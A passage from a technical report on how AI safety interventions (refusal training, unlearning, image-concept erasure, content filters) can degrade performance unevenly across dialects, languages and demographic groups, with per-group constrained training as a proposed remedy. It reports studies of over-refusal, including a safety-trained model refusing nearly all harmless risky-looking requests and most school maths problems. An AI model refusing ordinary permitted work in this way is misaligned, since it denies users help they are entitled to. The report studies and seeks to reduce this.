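| First name | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Earlier conversations | under 2% | under 2% |

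A test with names may therefore find little bias because the model hasn't inferred the user's race. But a third model, OLMo2 7B, showed the largest differences between dialects even though it never predicted that a user writing in AAE was Black. It was responding to the way the prompts were written. These differences matter just as much to people who write in AAE, but the remedy would have to address language rather than associations with race.

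**Names** also suggest age and social class, and one unusual name can distort a small list. *AgentFairBench* (2026) uses five names for each combination of race and gender, then drops each name in turn to see whether the result changes. It also gives men and women of the same race the same surnames where possible, so that only the first name signals gender. Results for names also matter in their own right. Eloundou and colleagues cite a survey of Muslims in which participants thought their name was one of the main reasons a language model might judge them unfairly.

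Rewriting a text in another dialect can also change its formality and the amount of swearing, so a disparity measured between the two versions may not be due to dialect alone. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) examined a widely used set of African American English tweets that crowd workers had rewritten in standard English. The workers had been told to correct the punctuation, spell out abbreviations and remove emoticons, which made the standard versions more formal. They had also been told to keep most swear words, but in more than 10 percent of the pairs the original contained more swearing than the rewrite. A toxicity filter could react to any of these differences. The GPT-2 detoxification experiment also used crowd workers' rewrites, so formality may explain part of its gap too.

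Translating standard English into AAE causes different problems. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* reports that rule-based programs often produce incoherent text and that language models do better. But *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites evidence that tests with artificial AAE underestimate the effects of the real dialect.

That study started from real tweets instead, and used a language model to translate them into standard English and back into AAE. To test whether models detected the same sentiment in both dialects, it counted only tweets for which the model gave the same answer to the original and the back-translation, and whose back-translation native speakers found natural. For Gemma 3, this filter raised agreement between the dialects only from 84.9 to 86.6 percent, so translation errors probably explain little of the disagreement. But the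 filter may also hide some bias, because it excludes the tweets on which the model was least consistent.

Self-descriptions are the clearest signal of a user's demographic group, but people seldom begin a request by stating their race. Adding a sentence that does so can also change a model's behaviour by itself, as it did in the test of Gemma described earlier.

Studies usually use another model to estimate the gender of people in generated images. If 10 percent of the executives in a generator's images are women, and the classifier mislabels 5 percent of each gender, it will report 14 percent women, because in every 100 images it correctly labels 9.5 women and mislabels 4.5 men as women. Equal error rates make an imbalance look smaller, and unequal ones can create an imbalance or hide it. A classifier with only two labels also can't show whether non-binary people appear. Human raters can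 check a sample of the images, but they too can judge only how a person looks.

### When a language model does the marking

Audits with thousands of replies usually use another language model as a judge to sort them. The two judges in *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* correlated at 0.990 on refusal rates but only 0.356 on rates of harmful answers.

One of that audit's researchers also read 50 replies on which the judges disagreed, and reports agreeing with one judge in 47 cases and the other in 41. These numbers can't both be right, because a person can agree with at most one of the judges on each reply. The high correlation on refusals is better evidence, but it doesn't rule out errors that affect some groups more than others. If a judge mistakes 1 percent of the useful answers about group A for refusals and 5 percent of those about group B, it creates a gap of 4 points where none exists.

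The remedy is to have people check replies for each group separately. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, did this for three languages in a study of how safety training affects helpfulness. A native speaker of each language compared about 100 pairs of replies. When neither the person nor the judge called a tie, the two preferred the same reply 88 to 93 percent of the time.

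Counting refusals can also miss a loss of quality. On two of that study's three tests, safety training changed refusal rates by similar amounts in English and other languages, but the judge still found that helpfulness fell by different amounts. An accuracy score that leaves out refusals can hide how often a model declines to answer. In Zahraei and colleagues' study, when models answered sensitive questions, they matched public opinion in Palestine more closely than in any other country studied, but they also refused questions about Palestine most often.

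### The bias amplification paradox

The wording of prompts can make a model look more biased than the data it learned from. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared images from Stable Diffusion with its training images for 62 occupations. They used four short prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and made 500 images per prompt for each occupation. They calculated:

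amplification = |percentage of women in generated images − 50| − |percentage of women in training images − 50|

In one example, women make up 25 percent of the engineers in the training images and 10 percent of those the model generates. The distance from an even split grows from 25 to 40 points, an amplification of 15 points, so the model seems to have exaggerated the imbalance.

But people who write captions tend to mention gender when it is unusual for the job. Captions stated the person's gender for 68 percent of the training images of female mechanics, compared with 30 percent for male mechanics. The test prompts never stated a gender, so the fair comparison is with training images whose captions don't state one either. In the example, women are 10 percent of the engineers in those images, the same share as in the images the model generates.

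The average amplification shrank as the researchers made the captions and prompts more alike.

| Comparison | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Captions that don't state a gender | 8.66 points |
| Captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 points |
| Captions that meet both conditions | 4.35 points |
| The captions themselves used as prompts | 0.68 points |

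Most of the apparent amplification therefore came from the method of comparison. This changes the explanation for the imbalance, but users do type short prompts, so they still see mostly male engineers.

This may help explain why OpenAI's filters for DALL·E 2 affected pictures of "a ceo" much more than they affected how often the word "woman" appeared in captions. Those pictures depend mainly on training images whose captions don't state a gender, and a count of the word "woman" misses those images.

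Small changes in a prompt can reverse a result. "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly images of men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly images of women. Comparing two versions of a generator on the same prompt avoids the mismatch between captions and prompts, but researchers still need to test several prompts to know whether the result holds for more than one phrase.

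### Isolating an induced gap

To find out whether refusal training makes a model worse for people who write in AAE, a researcher could train two copies of one base model. Both would get the same ordinary chat training. One would then get refusal data, and the other would get the same number of harmless examples. If the numbers differed, any difference between the copies might come from the amount of training. Repeating this from several random starting points would show how much two copies differ by chance.

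Both copies would then answer the same harmless requests in the same chat format. Native speakers would write each request in AAE and in equally informal standard English, to separate the effect of dialect from that of casual style. People who didn't know which copy had written a reply would judge whether it was useful. The induced gap is the usefulness lost in AAE minus the usefulness lost in standard English, with an interval that reflects both the choice of requests and the differences between training runs. The researcher would also need to include harmful requests in both dialects to check that the refusal training worked, because training that had no effect would induce no gap.

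Yoon, Park and Ritter applied much of this design to languages. They trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same 60,000 multilingual examples, then added 20,000 English safety examples for one copy and 20,000 ordinary examples for the other. They compared the copies on harmless prompts that look risky, and defined the loss of helpfulness from safety training as the percentage of comparisons in which the judge found the copy without safety examples more helpful.

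| Language | Cost |
|---|---|
| English | 57.9% |
| Vietnamese | 43.8% |
| Chinese | 41.5% |
| Arabic | 41.4% |
| Thai | 39.5% |

English speakers lost the most capability, although the paper's main conclusion is that speakers of other languages consistently lose more. That conclusion comes from a larger comparison of four released models with versions whose weights the researchers had edited to remove refusals. This is a weaker baseline because an edited model may still contain other effects of safety training. But the two methods agreed when the researchers used both on Qwen3 models, which suggests that the direction of the gap depends on the model and its safety data. The training may have had less effect in the other languages because the safety examples were only in English.

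The measure counts the comparisons that the safety-trained copy lost but doesn't subtract the ones it won. A loss rate of 41.5 percent in Chinese could therefore mean that safety training made the answers worse overall or better. Anyone who repeats the experiment should report wins, losses and ties for each group. Yoon, Park and Ritter suggest extending their work to dialects such as AAE. Many university laboratories could probably do this, given the model's size and the 80,000 training examples per copy.

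## How can training require that every group's capability be kept?

Developers can limit how much worse a model may become for each group, and train it to stay within every limit. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 already place such a limit, called a retention constraint, on the average performance of a language model or image generator. Nobody seems to have published a method that sets one for each demographic group while removing harmful content, although the mathematics is almost the same.

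### What the usual objective allows

Most unlearning and erasure methods minimise a weighted sum like the forget-retain objective described earlier:

objective = harm loss + w × average retention loss

The harm loss is high while the model still produces the unwanted content, and the retention loss measures its errors on the retain set. Refusal training often uses two similar terms, one for harmful requests paired with refusals and one for harmless requests paired with helpful answers.

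Suppose 95 percent of the retain set concerns group A and 5 percent concerns group B. Two versions of a model remove the harmful content equally well but damage the groups differently:

| | Rise in A's loss | Rise in B's loss | Average rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.030 |
| Version 2 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.029 |

Training will favour version 2 because its average is lower, even though B's loss rises ten times as much as A's. If these are losses per token, B's perplexity goes up by 22 percent and A's by 2 percent. Increasing w doesn't help, since version 2 has the lower average whatever the weight.

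The weighted sum also gives developers no direct control over how much ability the model loses. In *Constrained Entropic Unlearning*, Entesari, Hatami and colleagues (2025) therefore replaced it with a method that minimises the harm loss while keeping the average retention loss within a set limit, such as 1 percent above the original model's loss.

A cap on the average loss can still allow damage to a small group. If the average may rise by 0.05 and group B has a 5% weight in it, B's loss can rise by 1.0 while group A's stays the same. That rise multiplies B's perplexity by 2.7.

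### A cap for every group

The remedy is to give each group its own condition:

minimise H(new) subject to R_g(new) − R_g(original) ≤ ε for every group g

H is the harm loss, R_g is the average loss on harmless examples connected with group g, and ε is the largest rise in R_g that the developer will accept. With ε at 0.05, version 1 of the model passes and version 2 fails. The condition also limits the induced gap, because if no group's loss falls, the rises for any two groups can differ by at most ε.

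Ordinary training minimises a single number and can't handle separate conditions, so the developer combines everything into one expression, called the Lagrangian:

L = H(new) + sum over groups of λ_g × (R_g(new) − R_g(original) − ε)

Each λ_g is a multiplier that can't go below zero. Suppose an opponent chooses the multipliers to make L as large as possible. If any group exceeds its cap, its bracket is positive, and the opponent can make L as large as they like by raising that group's multiplier. If every group is within its cap, no bracket is positive, so the opponent can do no better than set every multiplier to zero, which leaves L equal to H. The model with the lowest L against this opponent therefore has the lowest harm loss of all the models that respect every cap.

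In practice, training alternates between changing the model's weights to reduce L and changing the multipliers to increase it. The slope of L with respect to λ_g is the bracket, so the multiplier update is:

new λ_g = max(0, old λ_g + η × (R_g(new) − R_g(original) − ε))

Here η is the step size. Take version 2 of the model, with ε at 0.05, η at 2 and both multipliers starting at zero:

- For group A, 0 + 2 × (0.02 − 0.05) = −0.06, so the multiplier stays at 0.
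- For group B, 0 + 2 × (0.20 − 0.05) = 0.30, so the multiplier becomes 0.30.

The next change to the weights will therefore reduce H + 0.30 × R_B. If B's rise then falls to 0.10, it is still above the cap, so the multiplier grows to 0.40. If the rise then falls to 0.03, the multiplier shrinks to 0.36. The calculation doesn't use B's share of the data, so a group with 5 percent of the examples gets as much protection as one with 95 percent.

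The alternating procedure is guaranteed to work only if the losses are convex, which roughly means that they have a single valley. Neural network losses are not convex, so a developer has to check every cap on new examples after training.

Letting every group's loss rise by the same percentage permits a larger increase for groups whose loss is already higher. In DeepMind's filtering experiment, the unfiltered model had a loss of 5.53 on tweets in African American English (AAE) and 4.77 on white-aligned tweets. A 1 percent limit would let loss rise by 0.055 on the AAE tweets and 0.048 on the white-aligned ones, so the dialect that the model already handled worse could lose more. The same researchers proved that a model can almost stop writing about a group while its perplexity barely changes. A limit on loss therefore also needs a check that the model still gives useful answers.

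### Generative models with a single cap

Entesari and colleagues tested their method on two standard unlearning benchmarks, where it matched or beat earlier methods. *SAUL* (2026) reverses the roles of the two losses. The developer sets a threshold for how much a language model must forget. Once the model reaches it, the pressure to forget can fall to zero, and the rest of training only protects the model's other abilities.

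*Z-Erase* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) erases concepts from a newer kind of image generator that processes the prompt and the image with the same weights. Earlier erasure methods made such a model produce noise. Z-Erase changes only how the model processes the prompt, and it uses a multiplier to protect unrelated concepts. When the loss on those concepts rises by more than a set tolerance in one training step, the multiplier grows, which gives them more weight in the next step.

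On a model called Z-Image Turbo, this reduced the number of nude body parts detected in a standard test from 649 to 161. FID (lower is better) rose only from 26.3 to 26.5. The older method UCE reduced detections slightly further, to 157, but raised FID to 38.4.

The tolerance in Z-Erase applies to each step, so longer training permits more total damage. Jiang and colleagues also pooled the concepts to preserve into one set and judged quality on 10,000 ordinary captions together. In their example, the model should lose "nude" from the prompt "a nude girl" and keep "girl". They didn't report whether it kept "girl" as well as it kept "boy".

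Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, came closest to individual caps. They argue that constraints on an average can create disparities between users, so they put a constraint on every training example of a language model. If a constraint is too strict for an unusual example, the method loosens it slightly, with a penalty for doing so. The method reduced the worst violations and largely preserved performance. But the constraints covered safety, preferences between function calls and output length, not any group's capability.

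### Worst loss and worst increase

Another approach is to train for whichever group is doing worst. GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimization) minimises the largest of the groups' losses:

minimise the maximum over groups of R_g(new)

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed an efficient way to do this. Each group has a weight that determines how much its examples count in training. After every batch, the algorithm multiplies each group's weight by exp(η × the group's loss), then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If η is 0.01 and two groups have constant losses of 1 and 2, their weights move from 50 and 50 percent to 27 and 73 percent in 100 steps.

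With ordinary settings, GroupDRO may make no difference. The researchers trained networks to recognise hair colour in celebrity photographs. The networks fitted the training photographs perfectly, so every group's training loss was near zero and GroupDRO had no worst group to improve. On new photographs, accuracy for the worst group was 41 percent with or without GroupDRO. The researchers then added a strong penalty on large weights, which stopped the networks from memorising the photographs. Worst-group accuracy was then 87 percent with GroupDRO and 38 percent with ordinary training.

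They also compared GroupDRO with balanced sampling, which draws equally from every group and then minimises the ordinary average loss. These are the accuracies for the worst group:

| Task | Ordinary training | Balanced sampling | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising types of bird | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Recognising hair colour | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Judging how two sentences relate | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

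Balanced sampling achieved most of the improvement on the two image tasks and none on the language task.

GroupDRO has a different problem when used for harm removal, because it measures how high a group's loss is instead of how much removal has raised it.

| | Loss before | Loss after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Group B | 3.0 | 3.1 | 0.1 |

GroupDRO would concentrate on B, even though harm removal damaged A five times as much. In DeepMind's experiment, text about Hispanic Americans similarly had the lowest loss of the four ethnic groups before harm removal and the largest increase afterward.

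A high loss may also be impossible to reduce. Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, give the example of patients whose medical tests were uninformative. No model can predict these patients' outcomes well, so extra training on them is wasted. The researchers instead minimised the largest excess loss of any group, where excess loss is the difference between a group's loss and an estimate of the lowest loss achievable for it.

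For harm removal, the natural reference is the original model's loss:

minimise the maximum over groups of (R_g(new) − R_g(original))

Subtracting the original model's losses wouldn't affect ordinary training, because they are constants and the same model would still have the lowest average loss. The subtraction matters only when training compares groups with one another. *ProMix* (2026) uses a similar objective, with a frozen reference model for comparison, to choose how much data from each source a robot should learn from. It doesn't involve harmful content or demographic groups.

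A cap suits harm removal better than this objective in one respect. Once every group is within its cap, all further training goes toward removing harmful content, whereas an objective based on the worst increase still directs training toward reducing even a trivial rise.

### Retraining a filter on six kinds of English

Kim and colleagues tested balanced sampling and GroupDRO on a safety filter in the second half of *Not Safe for All*. They trained filters of NSFW-T's design on their own image prompts, written in standard American English and rewritten by machine in five dialects. They kept each prompt and its five rewrites in the same set, either training or test, so no filter was tested on a prompt it had been trained on in another dialect. They varied the share of standard English while keeping the number of training prompts fixed, and trained each kind of filter from ten random starting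 points.

Their version of GroupDRO had twelve groups, one for harmful and one for harmless prompts in each variety, and sampled equally from them in each batch. To see which of these changes mattered, the researchers trained other filters with balanced sampling and the ordinary average loss. The false-positive gap below is the average difference, in percentage points, between a dialect's false positive rate and that of standard English.

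| Standard English in the training data | Method | Worst group's accuracy | False-positive gap | Standard deviation of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Ordinary training | 68.2% | 11.47 | 7.35 |
| 99.5% | Ordinary training | 84.6% | 5.24 | 6.80 |
| 99.5% | Balanced sampling | 90.8% | 3.00 | 5.56 |
| 99.5% | GroupDRO | 91.5% | 2.93 | 5.92 |
| 99% | Ordinary training | 99.5% | 0.12 | 0.25 |
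| One sixth | Ordinary training | 99.95% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

When 99.5 percent of the training data was standard English, balanced sampling cut the gap by 2.24 points, and GroupDRO's worst-group objective cut it by only another 0.07. Most of the gain therefore came from training the filter on a larger share of dialect. But results varied so much between runs that even the 2.24-point drop could be due to chance. Its standard error is about 2.8 points if the runs are independent.

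The better evidence for exposure is that the gap almost disappeared when adding dialect prompts reduced the share of standard English from 100 to 99 percent, without any special method.

These percentages represent very few prompts. The training set contained about 4,150 prompts, so 0.5 percent is about 21 dialect prompts, or roughly two for each combination of dialect and label. Balanced sampling repeated those prompts many times. The results may have varied so much because they depended on which prompts each filter happened to get.

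Kim and colleagues write that collecting equal amounts of safety data is practically infeasible for marginalised dialects. Their results suggest that a developer may need far less, since about 42 dialect prompts were nearly enough. However, the task was easy because the harmless and harmful prompts came from different collections and so differed in subject as well as harmfulness. The same language model also wrote the dialect in both the training and test data. Speech from real users would probably require more examples.

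The task is also too easy to be a good test of GroupDRO. According to Sagawa and colleagues, the method helps when a network can't fit all its training examples, but these filters could fit nearly all of them. A harder moderation task might show a larger benefit, as the sentence task did in the earlier study.

### Fitting the constraint to each intervention

Researchers have tested many of the parts needed to apply group constraints to harm removal, but the group versions described here are proposals that nobody seems to have tested in a generative model.

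**Unlearning, erasure and detoxification** need a group-stratified retain set, with a separate collection of harmless examples for each group. Every batch would include examples from each collection, and each collection would have its own multiplier. By contrast, OpenAI's reweighting of images restored the weight of different kinds of image in training but did not limit how much ability the model could lose.

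The most useful examples for preserving capability are those closest to the content being removed, because unlearning usually does more damage there. A developer removing hateful posts about Muslims would include ordinary posts about Ramadan, and one removing nudity would include images of swimmers and nursing mothers with different skin colours.

Examples closely related to the removed data are the hardest to protect. In *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) protect them in two phases. The first uses a constrained method to remove the unwanted data while preserving accuracy on less related examples. The second restores accuracy on the closely related ones, using only weight changes that don't undo the forgetting. A developer could include each group's most vulnerable examples in the second phase.

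**Refusal training** needs to pair harmful prompts that mention a group with similarly worded harmless prompts that mention the same group. For example, it could pair a request for an article arguing that a group doesn't deserve good schools with a request for one about the history of that group's schools. The model then can't use the group's name to decide when to refuse.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* shows that how closely harmless training examples match harmful requests can matter more than how many there are. The study trained an uncensored version of Llama 3 to refuse harmful requests, and added either about 22,000 general harmless examples or 248 made from the harmful requests themselves.

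| | Before training | With general examples | With matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests that look risky: refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| School maths problems: refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Harmful requests: not refused | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The matched examples prevented many unnecessary refusals, though the model still refused most of the harmless requests that looked risky. It also refused slightly fewer harmful requests. The study counted refusals by searching for set phrases and didn't report results by group.

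*Discern Truth from Falsehood* adds a stage before refusal training. In this stage, the model learns to separate its internal representations of toxic prompts from those of prompts that only look toxic, so that learning to refuse toxic prompts has less effect on the others. Paired prompts about the same group would also suit this stage.

Many developers train refusals with reinforcement learning, which can make group constraints interfere with one another. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and the algorithm divides their scores by how much they vary. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, found a problem when developers add up the reward and all the penalties before this division. Increasing one multiplier can change the overall spread, and therefore the influence of every other constraint.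 With a separate penalty for each of 20 groups, protecting one could weaken the protection of the other 19. (The "group" in the method's name is a set of answers, not of people.)

**Filters and guardrails** need thresholds that the developer has checked for every group. In the earlier example of a biased classifier, harmless text scored 0 on average for group A and 1 for group B, while harmful text scored 3. If the developer lets the filter flag at most 5 percent of either group's harmless text, the threshold must be at least 2.65. At 2.65, the filter flags 0.4 percent of A's harmless text and misses 36 percent of the harmful text.

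A stricter check therefore can't make up for a biased classifier. If retraining the classifier lowered group B's average score to 0, a threshold of 1.65 would meet the limit for both groups and miss only 9 percent of the harmful text.

A developer could limit how much text a training-data filter removes from each group, but would still have to train a model to measure any loss of ability. Using small models could reduce the compute this takes. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes an earlier method, DoReMi, that runs GroupDRO on a small language model to decide how much text from each domain to use in training a larger one. A developer could similarly compare small models trained with and without a filter, though losses in a small model may not predict those in a large one.

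### Missing labels and small groups

Developers often don't know which group a user or a piece of text belongs to, and may have good reasons not to ask. But retention constraints require group labels only for the retain set, and only during training. For explicit identity words and names, the developer writes the prompts and so knows which group each one mentions. For dialects, speakers can contribute text knowing what it will be used for.

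Group labels are harder to get when the developer wants to protect people in existing data. Some methods try to work without them, including FAUN, which Orsingher and colleagues designed for deleting people's data. *Fairness in Survival Analysis with Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) studies models that predict the time until an event such as death. It trains them to minimise the worst average error over any large enough part of the data, which protects groups that nobody has named, provided they are big enough.

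A drawback of training on the examples with the highest losses is that they may have nothing in common except errors in the data. In a simulation in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (2020), worst-case training concentrated on randomly noisy examples from the majority instead of on the minority that the model predicted badly. The paper proposes averaging out the noise among similar examples before looking for the worst ones. In text, random errors could include garbled web pages and wrong labels, so it is safer to use a named group with a carefully checked retain set where the developer can build such a set.

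Estimates for small groups are also noisy. Suppose the rise in loss varies between texts with a standard deviation of 0.3. With 100 texts, the 95 percent interval for a group's average rise is about ±0.06, which is wider than the cap of 0.05. With 1,000 texts, it is about ±0.02. A developer can therefore overlook real damage because of noise, or weaken harm removal to fix damage that didn't occur.

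One response is to treat small groups' losses as higher than measured. Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's number of training examples and C is a number the developer chooses. With C at 2, a group of 56 examples gets an extra 0.27 and a group of 3,500 gets 0.03. On the bird photographs, this raised the worst group's accuracy from 84.6 to 90.5 percent and lowered the average from 96.6 to 93.7. With C at 4, the adjustment was too large and the larger groups did worse.

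Konti and colleagues make a similar allowance by lowering their estimate of the best achievable loss more for small groups than for large ones. This makes small groups' excess loss look larger, so training is less likely to neglect them.

For a retention constraint, the developer could require the upper end of the interval, rather than the estimate itself, to be below the cap. The model would then fail the constraint for a group with only 100 texts unless its performance for that group improved. This gives the developer a reason to collect more examples, which the filter experiment also suggests would help most, though the rule may look unfair to the developer.

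### When caps limit removal

A set of caps can always be met, because the original model has a rise of zero for every group. The risk is that the only models within the caps are so close to the original that they still produce the harmful content.

Jiang and colleagues measured a mild version of this conflict. Their method left 148 nude body parts in the test images without the part of the objective that preserves other concepts, and 161 with it. Including that part also lowered FID from 30.0 to 26.5, so image quality improved a lot for a small loss in removal. A tighter tolerance weakened removal further. Oesterling and colleagues likewise found that fairness and unlearning compete in simple classifiers if the developer can give up only a fixed amount of accuracy.

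Theory also suggests a conflict. In *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025), a stronger penalty for unsafe behaviour raises the upper limit on how much capability a model could lose, though the actual loss may be far smaller.

A developer can use the multipliers to decide whether to raise a group's cap. If training has converged, a group's multiplier is approximately the amount the harm loss would fall per unit increase in that group's cap. With a multiplier of 0.30, raising the cap from 0.05 to 0.06 would lower the harm loss by about 0.003, which is probably not worth it. A very large multiplier means that the group's ordinary content is hard to separate from harmful content, and that better examples may help more than a higher cap.

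Few developers would accept less removal of the most dangerous material, such as instructions for making a weapon, in return for smaller group losses. They could first set the required level of removal, as in *SAUL*, and then minimise the largest increase in any group's loss.

### The original model and protection from abuse

Limiting how much each group's capability can change does not require fixing inequalities in the original model. GPT-2 was already much worse at African American English before detoxification, and it could have met every retention constraint while remaining much worse at it.

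The constraint limits only rises in loss, so it still allows improvement. A developer could add a separate target for each group, such as a minimum share of useful answers. The original model may not meet such a target, so there is no longer a guarantee that a model can satisfy all the conditions. The developer may need new training data as well as a new objective.

Z-Erase measures retention by how far the new model's predictions have moved from the original's, in any direction. If the preserved prompts included "a ceo", and the original model drew mostly men for it, this measure would penalise a shift towards drawing more women just as it penalises damage. A measure of whether the picture matches the prompt and looks right wouldn't penalise that shift.

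*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* and other audits found that models also protect some groups from abuse less than others. A cap on refusals of harmless requests could weaken a group's protection further if the model met the cap by refusing fewer requests about that group in general, including abusive ones.

The developer can prevent this with a second constraint for each group:

H_g(new) ≤ h for every group g

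Here H_g is the model's loss on abusive requests about group g, and h is the highest acceptable value. Together, the two constraints prevent training from helping a group in one way while failing it in the other. The filter experiment used twelve groups for this purpose, with one group for harmless prompts and one for harmful prompts in each dialect. In those tests, the average difference in detection between the dialects and standard English never exceeded 0.07 points.

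### Who chooses the groups

A list of constraints protects only the groups on it. A model could satisfy separate caps for Black people, for women and for Muslims and still become much worse for Black Muslim women. Adding combinations to the list quickly increases the number of examples needed. Six racial groups, three genders and four age bands make 72 combinations, which would require 72,000 examples at 1,000 each, even without religion, disability or dialect.

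Methods that protect any large enough part of the data don't need a list of groups, but someone still has to choose the minimum size. If the minimum is 5 percent of the data, a group that makes up 1 percent has no guarantee. Hounie and colleagues avoid this minimum by placing constraints on individual examples. But their method can loosen constraints that are hard to satisfy, which might often include those on examples from a rare dialect.

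Sagawa and colleagues report some evidence that GroupDRO can still work well when the groups are imperfectly specified, so a rough list may be better than none. Earlier audits can suggest which groups to start with, but they have concentrated on race, gender, religion and AAE, so a list based only on them would leave out people whom few researchers have studied.

The developer also chooses ε and what counts as a harmless example, and these choices can matter as much as the list. Speakers of a dialect could help write its retain set and judge whether the finished model still serves them, though members of a group won't always agree, as the study of reclaimed slurs found. If a company published its groups, its caps and the rise it measured for each group, outsiders could at least see which groups it had left out and test the model on those.
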